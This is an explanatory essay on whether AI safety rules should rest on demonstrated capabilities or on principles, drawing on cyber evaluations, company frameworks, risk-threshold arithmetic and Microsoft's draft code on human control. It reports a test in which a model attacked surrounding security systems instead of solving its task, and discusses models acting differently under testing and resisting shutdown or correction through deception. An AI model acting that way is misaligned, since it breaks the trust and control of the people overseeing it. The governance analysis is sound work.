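# Capability-grounded versus principle-based rules for AI safety and governance

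## What the two kinds of rule are

Laws, official codes and company policies on AI safety aim to keep AI from causing serious harm, but the people who write them disagree about what to base a developer's duties on. A capability-grounded rule ties those duties to what AI systems have shown they can do, in a test or in a real incident. A principle-based rule starts from a general aim or value, such as human control, and holds developers to it whatever current tests show. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. As the technology advances, a model can go from the frontier to well behind it within a year.

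Take help with cyberattacks. AI models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, which is useful both to people who defend a network and to people who want to break into it. A legislature that wanted to limit the danger could write either of these rules:

- Any developer whose model breaks into the simulated company network Zero Energy without human help must restrict access to the model's hacking abilities and monitor their use.
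- Developers must keep their AI systems safe and under human control.

Zero Energy is a real test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The capability-grounded rule would therefore require nothing of OpenAI for Sol and a definite set of precautions for both Astra models. Under the principle-based rule, OpenAI would have the same duty for all three, and a regulator or judge would have to work out what that duty required in each case.

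A quick way to sort rules is to ask whether the opposite test results would change the developer's duties. If they would, the rule is capability-grounded.

### Thresholds, evaluations and safeguards

OpenAI has already written itself a rule much like the one about Zero Energy. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of hacking ability. A model is at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is at the Critical level if it can either find zero-day flaws (flaws a program's makers don't yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. For a High model, OpenAI promises security controls and protections against misuse before outside release.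 For a Critical model, the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

Each level is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which further duties or safeguards begin to apply. To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it tends to behave. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as filtering a model's outputs, restricting who may use it or securing it against theft.

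On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can attack known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set of 20 recent, serious ones. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. In a separate test run by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer once the browser opened a single file.

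OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The company added monitoring that can stop a task midway and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It then judged the remaining risk low enough for release. The same document describes an evaluation of behavior, in which testers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack, to see whether a model would attack those systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

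Foresight and value judgments, as well as evidence, help decide where a capability-grounded rule sets its threshold. Tests show that a model has an ability. The step from ability to harm comes from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a particular harm, and some of these harms have never happened. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that harms without precedent may still require significant safeguards. It also makes a value judgment when it counts a harm as severe if it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. No evaluation could show that this is the right place for the line. The rule is still capability-grounded, because the duty begins only when there is evidence that a model has the ability.

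### Wording and justification

How specifically a rule is worded is a separate question from what justifies the duty it imposes, which may be a capability that someone has demonstrated, or a value or forecast. People often confuse the two questions by treating "principle-based" as another word for "vague".

Legal writers usually distinguish rules from principles by their wording. *From Principles to Rules*, a paper on regulating frontier AI, contrasts the principle that AI systems should be safe and secure with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. It treats the two as ends of a spectrum, and a regulator can choose any point on it for each requirement. The wording of a requirement doesn't determine what the duty is based on, so combining the two distinctions gives four possibilities.

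| | Rests on demonstrated capability | Rests on a value or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Specific wording | Developers must restrict access to any model that solves Zero Energy without human help | Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations |
| General wording | Developers must add safeguards once a model gives attackers enough help to cause severe harm | Developers must keep their AI systems safe and under human control |

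Of these combinations, people most often misplace the training ban. It looks technical and evidence-based because it has a number in it, but the number describes the size of the training run, which a developer can work out before the model exists. The ban would rest on a forecast that models of that size will be too dangerous, or on the view that nobody should take the chance. A limit of this kind is a compute threshold, a count of training operations used as a stand-in for capability. Governments have used such thresholds for milder rules than a ban. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models pose systemic risk if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting thresholds at 10²⁶. The link between training size and ability is largely an observed fact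 for past models, but applying it to the next model is still a prediction.

Google DeepMind has adopted something close to the opposite combination, a capability-based rule in general wording. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading companies' cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift here means how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with the other means they have. The wording does not specify how much uplift is sufficient. The paper points out that the same model could meet OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns what the model can do, without meeting Google DeepMind's, which concerns how much extra harm would follow. Companies also tend to rely on their own private tests, so outsiders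 have trouble checking whether a model has crossed either threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that many company thresholds do not specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert, though a model that is of little use to a novice may be of great use to an expert.

Some common complaints about these rules are therefore about wording rather than justification. Capability-grounded rules can be vague too, and rules go out of date mostly because their wording is very specific, whatever their justification. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's terms.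 A rule that names Zero Energy would probably go out of date in the same way, since the leading models already solve it. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, lists both precision and flexibility among the requirements for a good legal definition. Drafters have to trade one off against the other in both columns of the table.

### From lists of principles to company thresholds

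Principle-based rules came before capability-grounded ones. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published 23 principles after a conference at Asilomar in California, including that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. In 2019 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles calling for AI to respect human rights and democratic values and to be secure and safe throughout its life. Neither list had tests or thresholds attached. AI systems at the time had little dangerous general ability to measure.

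Company policies with capability thresholds date from 2023, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. These policies consist largely of if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has a given capability, given safeguards must be in place. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to state the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless they reduced it. That point is a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and size of the harm that people will tolerate. Most of the companies that have published a framework instead use capability thresholds,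 presumably because testing a model for an ability is easier than estimating the odds of a catastrophe.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its latest count, lists twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025. Nine of the policies include capability thresholds, and the exceptions are Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. A companion list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six Seoul signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The policies also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since 2023. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its cyber category without ever having set a threshold for it, as Anterola and colleagues note. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its own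 framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The policies began as voluntary but now overlap with legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to explain how its practices fit emerging requirements in California and the EU.

### Where the sides part

A capability-grounded rule has to turn test results into real-world duties, but an evaluation shows only what a model did under test conditions. When the British government released AISI's first report on the abilities of advanced models, it stated in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the findings came from controlled tests and were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk. Some dangers also lack a good test. OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks it can measure and keeps a separate research list for several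 others, including a model's ability to perform differently in safety tests than in real use.

The sides also disagree about whether a rule tied to tests takes effect soon enough. In April 2026 AISI reported that a model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December two models had beaten Zero Energy. If abilities can grow that much in eight months, a duty that begins only after a demonstration may leave developers little time to build safeguards. Supporters of thresholds can answer that nobody has to wait for proof, and they can point to August 2026, when OpenAI announced only that it had not ruled the ability out.

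Principles may also be hard to enforce. *From Principles to Rules* concedes that high-level principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce, though it recommends starting with them, under close supervision, while regulators learn what works. A company accused of failing to keep its systems "under human control" could reply that it could not have known what the phrase required. That reply has constitutional weight in the United States. Schuett cites a 1926 Supreme Court ruling that a law violates due process if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning.

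## The case for rules tied to what AI systems have been shown to do

If a rule covers any model that can break into Zero Energy, a simulated network, without human help, a developer can run the test to find out whether its model is covered, and a regulator who doubts the result can run it too. If they disagree, they can argue about whether the testers got the model's best performance, whether it had seen similar problems in training, and how closely the simulated network resembles a real one. More testing will settle some of these arguments, but it won't settle whether AI will one day escape human control, because two people can accept every test result so far and still disagree about that.

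A limit on training compute is at least as clear as a rule tied to capabilities, so clarity alone does not justify capability-based rules. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares possible triggers by how closely they track risk. Training compute is easy to measure but is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capability is a better proxy, and developers can measure it far more reliably than they can estimate risk itself.

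Safeguards can delay a release, shut out customers and tie up scarce security staff, which is another reason to wait until a dangerous capability has been demonstrated before requiring them. Under a capability-grounded rule, a developer whose model is far below the threshold pays for little beyond the tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, describes the possible drawbacks of premature or badly designed regulation. Startups would struggle with compliance costs that large companies can absorb, open-source developers would face new barriers, and defenders might lose the use of current AI tools. Some researchers would also drop projects, and nobody can count the innovations those projects would have produced. The report weighs these drawbacks against the severe harm that could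 follow if dangerous abilities arrive early and nobody has prepared.

Supporters also worry that lawmakers who guess wrong will write lasting mistakes into law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the early internet as a case where first choices about design and governance shaped what came after. It concludes that policymakers should assess risks early, while those choices are still open. This evidence supports both sides, because a bad early rule can last, but so can the habits an industry forms without one. The report recommends building in a way to change thresholds, including the metrics they use.

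### Present systems and future ones

Supporters of capability-grounded rules disagree about how to treat abilities that no AI system has yet. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wants policymakers to concentrate on existing systems. In February 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit, she set out three principles for AI policy in the *Financial Times*. The first was that policy should follow "science, not science fiction". Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on science*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, explains that she meant policy should reflect the current reality of AI rather than grand visions of the future, "whether utopia or apocalypse". She argued that chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness, and that far-fetched scenarios distract policymakers from vital challenges. She also asked for pragmatic policies that encourage innovation,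 and for open access to models, because limits on access most hurt academics and others with few resources.

Li's idea of evidence is broader than the slogan suggests. The California report, which the state's governor requested and she led with two others, counts prediction, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harms. In September 2026 she told Bloomberg that developers should not be the only judges of their systems' safety. According to 凤凰网科技's *李飞飞谈AI安全* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, she wanted independent bodies and academics to set benchmarks, with industry and government sharing the responsibility. She also appealed to values that no benchmark could establish, saying that people must stay in control of AI and speaking of human dignity and autonomy.

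Li's point about consciousness matters less for misuse than it may seem, because a model can find a browser flaw for someone with harmful intentions without having any intentions of its own. "Current reality" also changes quickly. A model first completed AISI's easier simulated attack only about 14 months after Li's article, so a policymaker who had set that possibility aside as far-fetched would have had little time to reconsider.

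Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on if-then commitments in 2023, argues that policymakers and companies should write the duties before AI systems have the abilities that would trigger them. In a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he accepted that even the best models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks to international security. But he worried that dangerous abilities might emerge quickly, while some of the safeguards against them would take a long time to develop. For example, nobody then knew how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests without also making it refuse nearly everything else.

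An if-then commitment lets people who disagree about the future agree on a rule. Someone who expects a dangerous ability next year will expect the safeguards next year too. Someone who thinks the ability will never come can sign the same commitment and expect it to require little more than some testing. The commitment also helps a company plan. If its researchers predict that a model will reach the threshold in two years, its security team knows when the defenses have to be ready.

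Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, went on to ask which abilities deserve this treatment. He calls them tripwire capabilities, meaning abilities that could pose serious catastrophic risks and should therefore trigger strong, possibly costly safeguards. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The damage also had to be likely to stay high after society had responded. Fraud is his example of a threat that may fail this test, because banks would notice the first wave and improve their defenses. He left out dangers with cheap and quick remedies as well, on the grounds that developers can simply apply the remedy now. That left six candidates:

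- advising a nonexpert on how to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources to develop far more damaging weapons of this kind
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws
- making professional persuasion, such as political campaigning, far more effective for each dollar spent
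- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself.

Karnofsky called the list a sketch. No one had yet published an in-depth analysis of how any of the six abilities would cause harm, and he thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for the two cyber abilities than for some of the others. Yet less than two years later, Astra's zero-days showed that software flaws had become a practical problem. A legislature that considered only the models of 2024 would have had no rule ready. This is good evidence for writing some duties in advance, though it concerns only one of the six abilities.

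### Automatic triggers and national rules

Sarma and colleagues agree with Karnofsky that demonstrated capabilities should prompt action. They would apply this to security policy, because a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy access to it. Labor policy could follow measured effects on jobs and wages, while support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. For security, they would also have governments plan for dangerous abilities to arrive at the early end of the plausible range. If those abilities arrive later, governments will have built their testing capacity sooner than needed, which is much less harmful than not having it in time.

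Sarma and colleagues would rather treat capability milestones as a reason to reassess plans than as tripwires that set off a response automatically. If AI systems automated more than half of AI research, for example, planners who had assumed slow progress would have to revise their assumptions. The researchers point out that AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were supposed to stay hard for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any one of these events. Experts struggle to specify a threshold in advance, then argue about what it means when a model crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

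The history they cite is weaker evidence against automatic triggers than it looks. Governments had not promised to act when a model passed a bar exam, so their inaction is poor evidence of what happens when someone has made a promise. Unlike reassessment, a limit set beforehand makes it harder for companies to decide after the event that a risk was acceptable, which, as Koessler and colleagues note, they have strong incentives to do. A company can still get around the limit if it is free to rewrite it, as Anthropic has done. Karnofsky thought from the start that voluntary promises would not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and that the commitments would eventually need the force of law. He guessed that regulators might be able to write such laws in about two years.

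Almost exactly two years later, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation in the United States that could change as the technology does, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wants common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules on reporting incidents, and shared measures of how far AI is speeding up its own development. The duties would fall on the handful of well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems, in proportion to capabilities and risks, and would spare startups and researchers far from the frontier. Three months earlier, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had proposed making CAISI, a federal body that tests AI models, the government's main institution for frontier safety.

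OpenAI has an interest in a national law, which would bind its closest rivals to precautions that OpenAI says it already takes. Still, it changed its position in the way the capability-grounded view recommends. Lehane announced support for four California bills, some of which he said the company had previously declined to endorse. It reconsidered because of the recent jump in what models could do. His proposal is not purely capability-grounded, however, because it also asks governments to preserve "meaningful human control", an aim that doesn't depend on test results.

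### An if-then rule, step by step

Karnofsky's primer works through one rule in detail. The rule's threat model starts from the fact that few people know how to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those want to. An expert might be able to guide a novice remotely by exchanging messages, pictures and video. If an AI model could take the expert's place, everyone with access to the model would have an adviser, and many more people could carry out an attack.

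The rule then has to specify exactly which ability would create this danger. Karnofsky imagines a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no deep knowledge of the subject. The model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10%.

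This is hard to test directly. The ideal experiment would ask one group of novices to make a real weapon with the model's help and another group to try without it, which nobody could permit. Testers can instead use a harmless organism that presents similar difficulties in the laboratory. They can also have a human expert play the AI over a chat service to learn which steps novices find hardest, and then turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. The easiest option is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

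A model that can't answer the questions in an easy test is very unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the whole project. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because answering questions is far easier than giving months of practical advice. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and developers can no longer rely on those tests for reassurance. Karnofsky therefore wants each tripwire paired with what he calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For this rule, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that succeeded might still be unable to cause harm in the real world, but no practical test would be left to show it. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume that the model may well have the ability and act on that assumption.

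Even a well-chosen test can mislead. A model may do badly because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, or do well because it memorized similar problems in training. Partly for this reason, the threshold that triggers the safeguards should sit below the tripwire, so that the duty begins when test results suggest a model is getting close. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra left a gap of this kind between the two.

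The safeguards must prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice out of the model and a thief from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Someone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what people ask for, or try to remove the knowledge altogether. The developer then has a group of people, called a red team, try to break the protections, and treats them as good enough only if the team fails.

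The developer may release the model if the safeguards hold. Otherwise it may not release the model or even keep a copy, so in practice it has to pause development when the warning signs appear. The Carnegie Endowment primer treats publishing the weights as a separate case. Anyone could strip the protections from a published model, so a rule might forbid publication above the threshold. But open models also bring large benefits, and a risk that justifies tighter security for a private model may not be serious enough to justify withholding the weights from the public.

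### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Karnofsky's figure of 10% is a suggestion, and another author could have chosen 1% or 30%. Koessler and colleagues describe a more principled way to choose a figure. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold. It then models how the AI system could lead to harm and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. Nuclear regulators in the United States already use risk thresholds to decide what safety measures to require.

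A simple formula shows how the method could work:

added expected harm = number of actors × chance that each tries × rise in the chance of success × harm per success

The third term is uplift, and it is the only one that describes the model. The other three describe the world around it. To find the threshold, set the added harm equal to the tolerable limit and solve for the uplift:

largest tolerable rise = tolerable harm ÷ (number of actors × chance that each tries × harm per success)

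As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people have the means to attempt an attack, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, a successful attack kills 10,000 people, and society will tolerate at most 10 added expected deaths a year from this source. There would be one attempt every ten years on average, and the largest tolerable rise in an attack's chance of success would be 10 ÷ (1,000 × 0.0001 × 10,000), or 0.01. A model would cross the threshold if it raised a novice's chance of success by more than one percentage point, for example from 1% to anything above 2%.

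The chance that each person tries is probably the least certain of these numbers, so the table varies it and keeps the others fixed. The last column gives the number of people a trial would need in each of its two groups, one with the model and one without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that 1% succeed without the model.

| Chance that each person tries in a year | Expected attempts | Largest tolerable rise in the chance of success | People needed in each group |
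|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | One a year | 0.1 percentage points | About 163,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | One in 10 years | 1 percentage point | About 2,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | One in 100 years | 10 percentage points | About 85 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One in 1,000 years | 100 percentage points | No model could exceed the limit |

A tenfold error in either direction moves the threshold tenfold. At one end of the table, the threshold is so low that no affordable study could show whether a model had crossed it, while at the other end even a perfect adviser would be acceptable. The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, though people may be more willing to try once they have expert help. If the model in the example raised the chance of success from 1% to 2% and also doubled the number of attempts, it would add 30 expected deaths a year, three times the limit.

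Better data could narrow the range, but no single organization has all of it. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them. Governments hold the intelligence on how many people might attempt an attack and how capable they are of carrying it out. A company that sets its threshold alone has to guess at the numbers that matter most, and has a commercial reason to guess low. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among several outside assessors, each judging only one stage of the attack.

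How much harm to tolerate is a value judgment, and societies have made it inconsistently. Among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues discuss, the accepted yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Even the loosest of these limits allows only 0.001 expected deaths a year, one ten-thousandth of what the limit in the example allows. A regulator who applied it to AI would have to forbid any uplift that a test could detect. AI may offer larger benefits than most of those industries, which could justify a looser limit, but someone would have to argue for that openly.

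Because the estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Writing down the risk threshold is still useful because it exposes assumptions that a phrase like "substantial chance" hides, and lets a company check whether it is being much stricter about biological weapons than about cyberattacks without good reason.

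### Whether the model is the right thing to regulate

Whether a model's ability, such as breaking into a company's network, leads to harm depends on who uses it, what defenses they meet and how carefully the developer behaves. The Astra models, for example, solved Zero Energy without the cyber safeguards that ordinary customers get. Critics of capability thresholds would therefore base the duties on something other than capability.

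Use-based rules cover what people do with AI, however capable the model is. Utah, for example, requires chatbots in various applications to identify themselves as artificial. Context-based rules address the environment a model operates in, and may strengthen the defenses there. One of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed would require gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards, which would make it harder for anyone with dangerous instructions to obtain the DNA to carry them out. Entity-based rules apply to a developer as an organization, based on its size or spending, and govern matters such as security and incident reporting.

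Supporters of capability thresholds accept much of the premise. "No AI risk is only about AI," as Karnofsky puts it. Sarma and colleagues, citing the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, add that real-world barriers partly determine whether a new ability favors attackers at all. Koessler and colleagues discuss the comparison with electricity suppliers, who could not foresee everything customers would do with electricity or fairly be held responsible for it. They call this a valid concern and respond by limiting the scope of the rule, arguing that duties on the developer make the most sense where a single event could cause large-scale harm, where later intervention is unlikely to work, and where no other company stands between the developer and the harm.

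Biological weapons fit that description. Using one is already a crime, and someone planning mass murder is unlikely to be deterred by another rule about chatbots. The developer may be the last party able to act before the attack. The other terms of the formula still account for context. If gene screening stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, a model that gave novices a two-point advantage in a laboratory trial would add only one point outside the laboratory, and the regulator could raise the threshold accordingly.

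The critics have a stronger case on other harms. Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments suit a small number of distinct catastrophes, and that risks that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate. It may be better to watch for those risks and react to them. A capability threshold also can't always determine what the safeguard should be. An AI that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them, so banning access could leave everyone less safe. For persuasion, Karnofsky suggests that the best response might sometimes be to let everyone use the model, because a restriction would favor people willing to break it.

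Rules about the developer's conduct conflict least with capability thresholds. Most of the safeguards in an if-then rule are duties of conduct, such as guarding the weights, monitoring use and stopping when the protections fail, and the threshold only sets when those duties begin. The two approaches give different results when a small company builds a dangerous model. Lehane would confine federal duties to a few rich laboratories, yet he also expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. If he is right, a law that selects developers by their resources will eventually miss some developers whose models would fail the same tests.

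## The case for rules built on principles

A capability threshold covers only abilities that someone has named in advance and found a way to test. If a risk on OpenAI's research list became a real danger next year, the company could release a model that posed it without crossing any threshold. A developer with a general duty to keep its systems safe and under human control would have to address the danger as soon as it knew about it, and perhaps sooner if a careful developer would have noticed it.

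Some duties also have little to do with how capable a system is. Suppose a welfare office uses a simple scoring program to cut off people's benefits, and nobody at the office can explain or reverse its decisions. The program would fall far below any threshold for dangerous capability. The people who lose their benefits would still be wronged, even if the program made fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced, because they have nobody to appeal to. Supporters of principles think the same holds for far more powerful systems, because people are owed a say in decisions that govern their lives, however well the system scores on benchmarks.

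Supporters add that principles outlast particular models and are harder to satisfy by ticking boxes. Both advantages come from general wording, which a capability-grounded rule can also have. They still favor principles in practice, because a duty based on a value can stay general for decades, while one tied to test results must eventually specify the tests.

### General and specific wording compared

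A law can require drivers to stay below 70 miles per hour, or it can require them to drive at a reasonable speed. *From Principles to Rules* uses this example to compare rule-based and principle-based regulation, and finds that each is strong where the other is weak.

| | Specific rule | General principle |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Companies can work out beforehand what they may do | Companies have to guess how the regulator will see it, and the regulator may be biased or arbitrary |
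| Enforcement | Cheaper, because checking is mostly mechanical | Costlier, because the regulator judges each case separately |
| Ageing | Needs frequent updates when technology changes quickly | Needs fewer updates |
| Expertise | Policymakers must know which behavior is adequate | Companies must work it out, and they are more likely to have the knowledge |
| Effect on effort | Companies may tick boxes or exploit loopholes | Companies have a reason to invent better safeguards, but may do too little or too much |

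Volkswagen is the paper's example of a company gaming a specific rule. Its diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A duty to keep exhaust clean on the road would have made the trick pointless, provided that someone measured it there.

American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low. The requirements failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and were also widely considered too burdensome. From the 1990s, the regulator relied more on principles. The paper warns against pushing the comparison with AI too far. The US military developed nuclear technology first, so nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry did. AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry, which gives them even more reason to avoid writing detailed rules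 early.

This is partly why *From Principles to Rules* recommends starting with principles and close supervision. The few practices that are already well understood could have specific rules from the start. Independent third parties should share supervision with regulators, governments should urgently build their own expertise, and the requirements should probably become more specific over time.

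This advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also assumes that regulators lack expertise and information, but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Finally, it assumes that developers can cope with legal uncertainty, and that their incentives do not match the public interest.

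The assumption about incentives fits poorly with the rest. By the paper's own reasoning, a regulator who expects companies to interpret a principle in their own favor should either prescribe their behavior or watch them closely. Since the paper advises against prescribing much at first, its recommendation depends on close supervision. If a government passed the principles but put off hiring supervisors, companies could interpret them in their own favor, with neither detailed rules nor close oversight to prevent it.

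Some of the practices have also matured since 2024. Most leading developers now test their models for dangerous abilities before release, so a specific rule requiring these tests would be less risky than it would have been then. The case for general wording is stronger on unsettled questions, such as how many people it takes to supervise a thousand AI agents.

### When a detailed rule is worth writing

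Louis Kaplow, a legal economist, put the trade-off in terms of cost. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), he argued that the difference is one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act. With a standard, which is the legal term for a general requirement such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a court or regulator supplies much of the content afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to write, and a standard costs more to apply. The rule is worth its extra cost once enough cases arise:

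break-even number of cases = extra drafting cost ÷ saving per case

A case here means any time somebody has to work out what the law requires. This includes a company paying for legal advice before it releases a model, even if nobody ever takes the company to court.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator could write a detailed protocol for testing whether a model's hacking abilities make it unsafe to release. The protocol would cost $3 million more to write than a sentence telling developers to take adequate care. On each release, it would save $50,000 in arguments between lawyers, engineers and officials over what counts as adequate. It would break even after $3 million ÷ $50,000, or 60 releases, which would take three years if the industry makes 20 relevant releases a year.

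The calculation assumes that the protocol stays useful for that long. The table shortens its life and keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Useful life of the protocol | Releases covered | Total saving | Saving minus extra drafting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 200 | $10 million | $7 million |
| 3 years | 60 | $3 million | $0 |
| 2 years | 40 | $2 million | −$1 million |
| 8 months | About 13 | About $0.7 million | About −$2.3 million |

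AI models beat Zero Energy roughly eight months after they first completed AISI's easier simulated attack. A protocol built around the easier attack would have become nearly useless for telling the leading models apart before it had recovered a quarter of its cost.

The number of cases a rule covers matters just as much. Frontier safety rules apply to few companies, which favors general wording. A rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as artificial might apply to 2,000 product launches a year, so with the same costs, a detailed version would pay for itself in 11 days.

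A regulator can also make detail worthwhile by making it cheap to revise. If updating the protocol cost only $500,000, each update would break even after ten releases, or six months, so an update that lasted eight months would be worth its cost. This is a reason to put the principle in a statute and the test protocol where officials can change it more easily. *From Principles to Rules* observes that legislation usually takes the longest to update. Voluntary standards can be slow too, because the bodies that write them often need many interested parties to agree.

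The formula counts the cost of administering the law but omits the harm the law is meant to prevent. Including that harm could favor either specific tests or general duties. A developer that passes an outdated test may stop looking for dangers the test misses. But a developer that can't tell what a general duty requires may omit a precaution it would willingly have taken, and Kaplow considered it important that people can learn the content of a rule at lower cost. For frontier AI, outdated tests are probably the worse problem at the moment, since the leading developers can afford good advice and their models change every few months.

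### Human control in Microsoft's draft code

People on different sides of this debate appeal to human control more readily than to any other principle. Even Fei-Fei Li and OpenAI, who want policy to follow the evidence, appeal to it. The principle is easy to agree on while it stays general, but Microsoft has gone further than most by writing out what control would require of a model.

Microsoft's AI division published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on September 14, 2026, and asked for public comments over six weeks. The code covers MAI, the models that Microsoft builds itself. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company has a single overriding objective, that humans must retain meaningful control over AI. The premise is a forecast, reported in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026),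 that superintelligent systems will surpass human performance in most tasks in the next decade. The code's duties apply to every MAI model, including models far too weak to escape human control, and no test result could trigger or cancel them.

Microsoft has a separate, capability-grounded policy for the same danger, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which treats loss of control as one of the abilities the company assesses in its most advanced models. A model has this ability if it can undermine human control, for example by deception, to the point where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The framework covers whether a model could resist, while the code forbids a model to resist even if it has no chance of succeeding. There is good reason to want both, because developers who train weak models to accept correction can find out how well the training works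 while a failure would still do little harm.

Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes the main requirements on control:

- A model must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown.
- It must not obscure the record of its actions or hide information from human auditors.
- Work it does on its own must have an agreed stopping condition, and it may not continue or restart past that point without fresh authorization.
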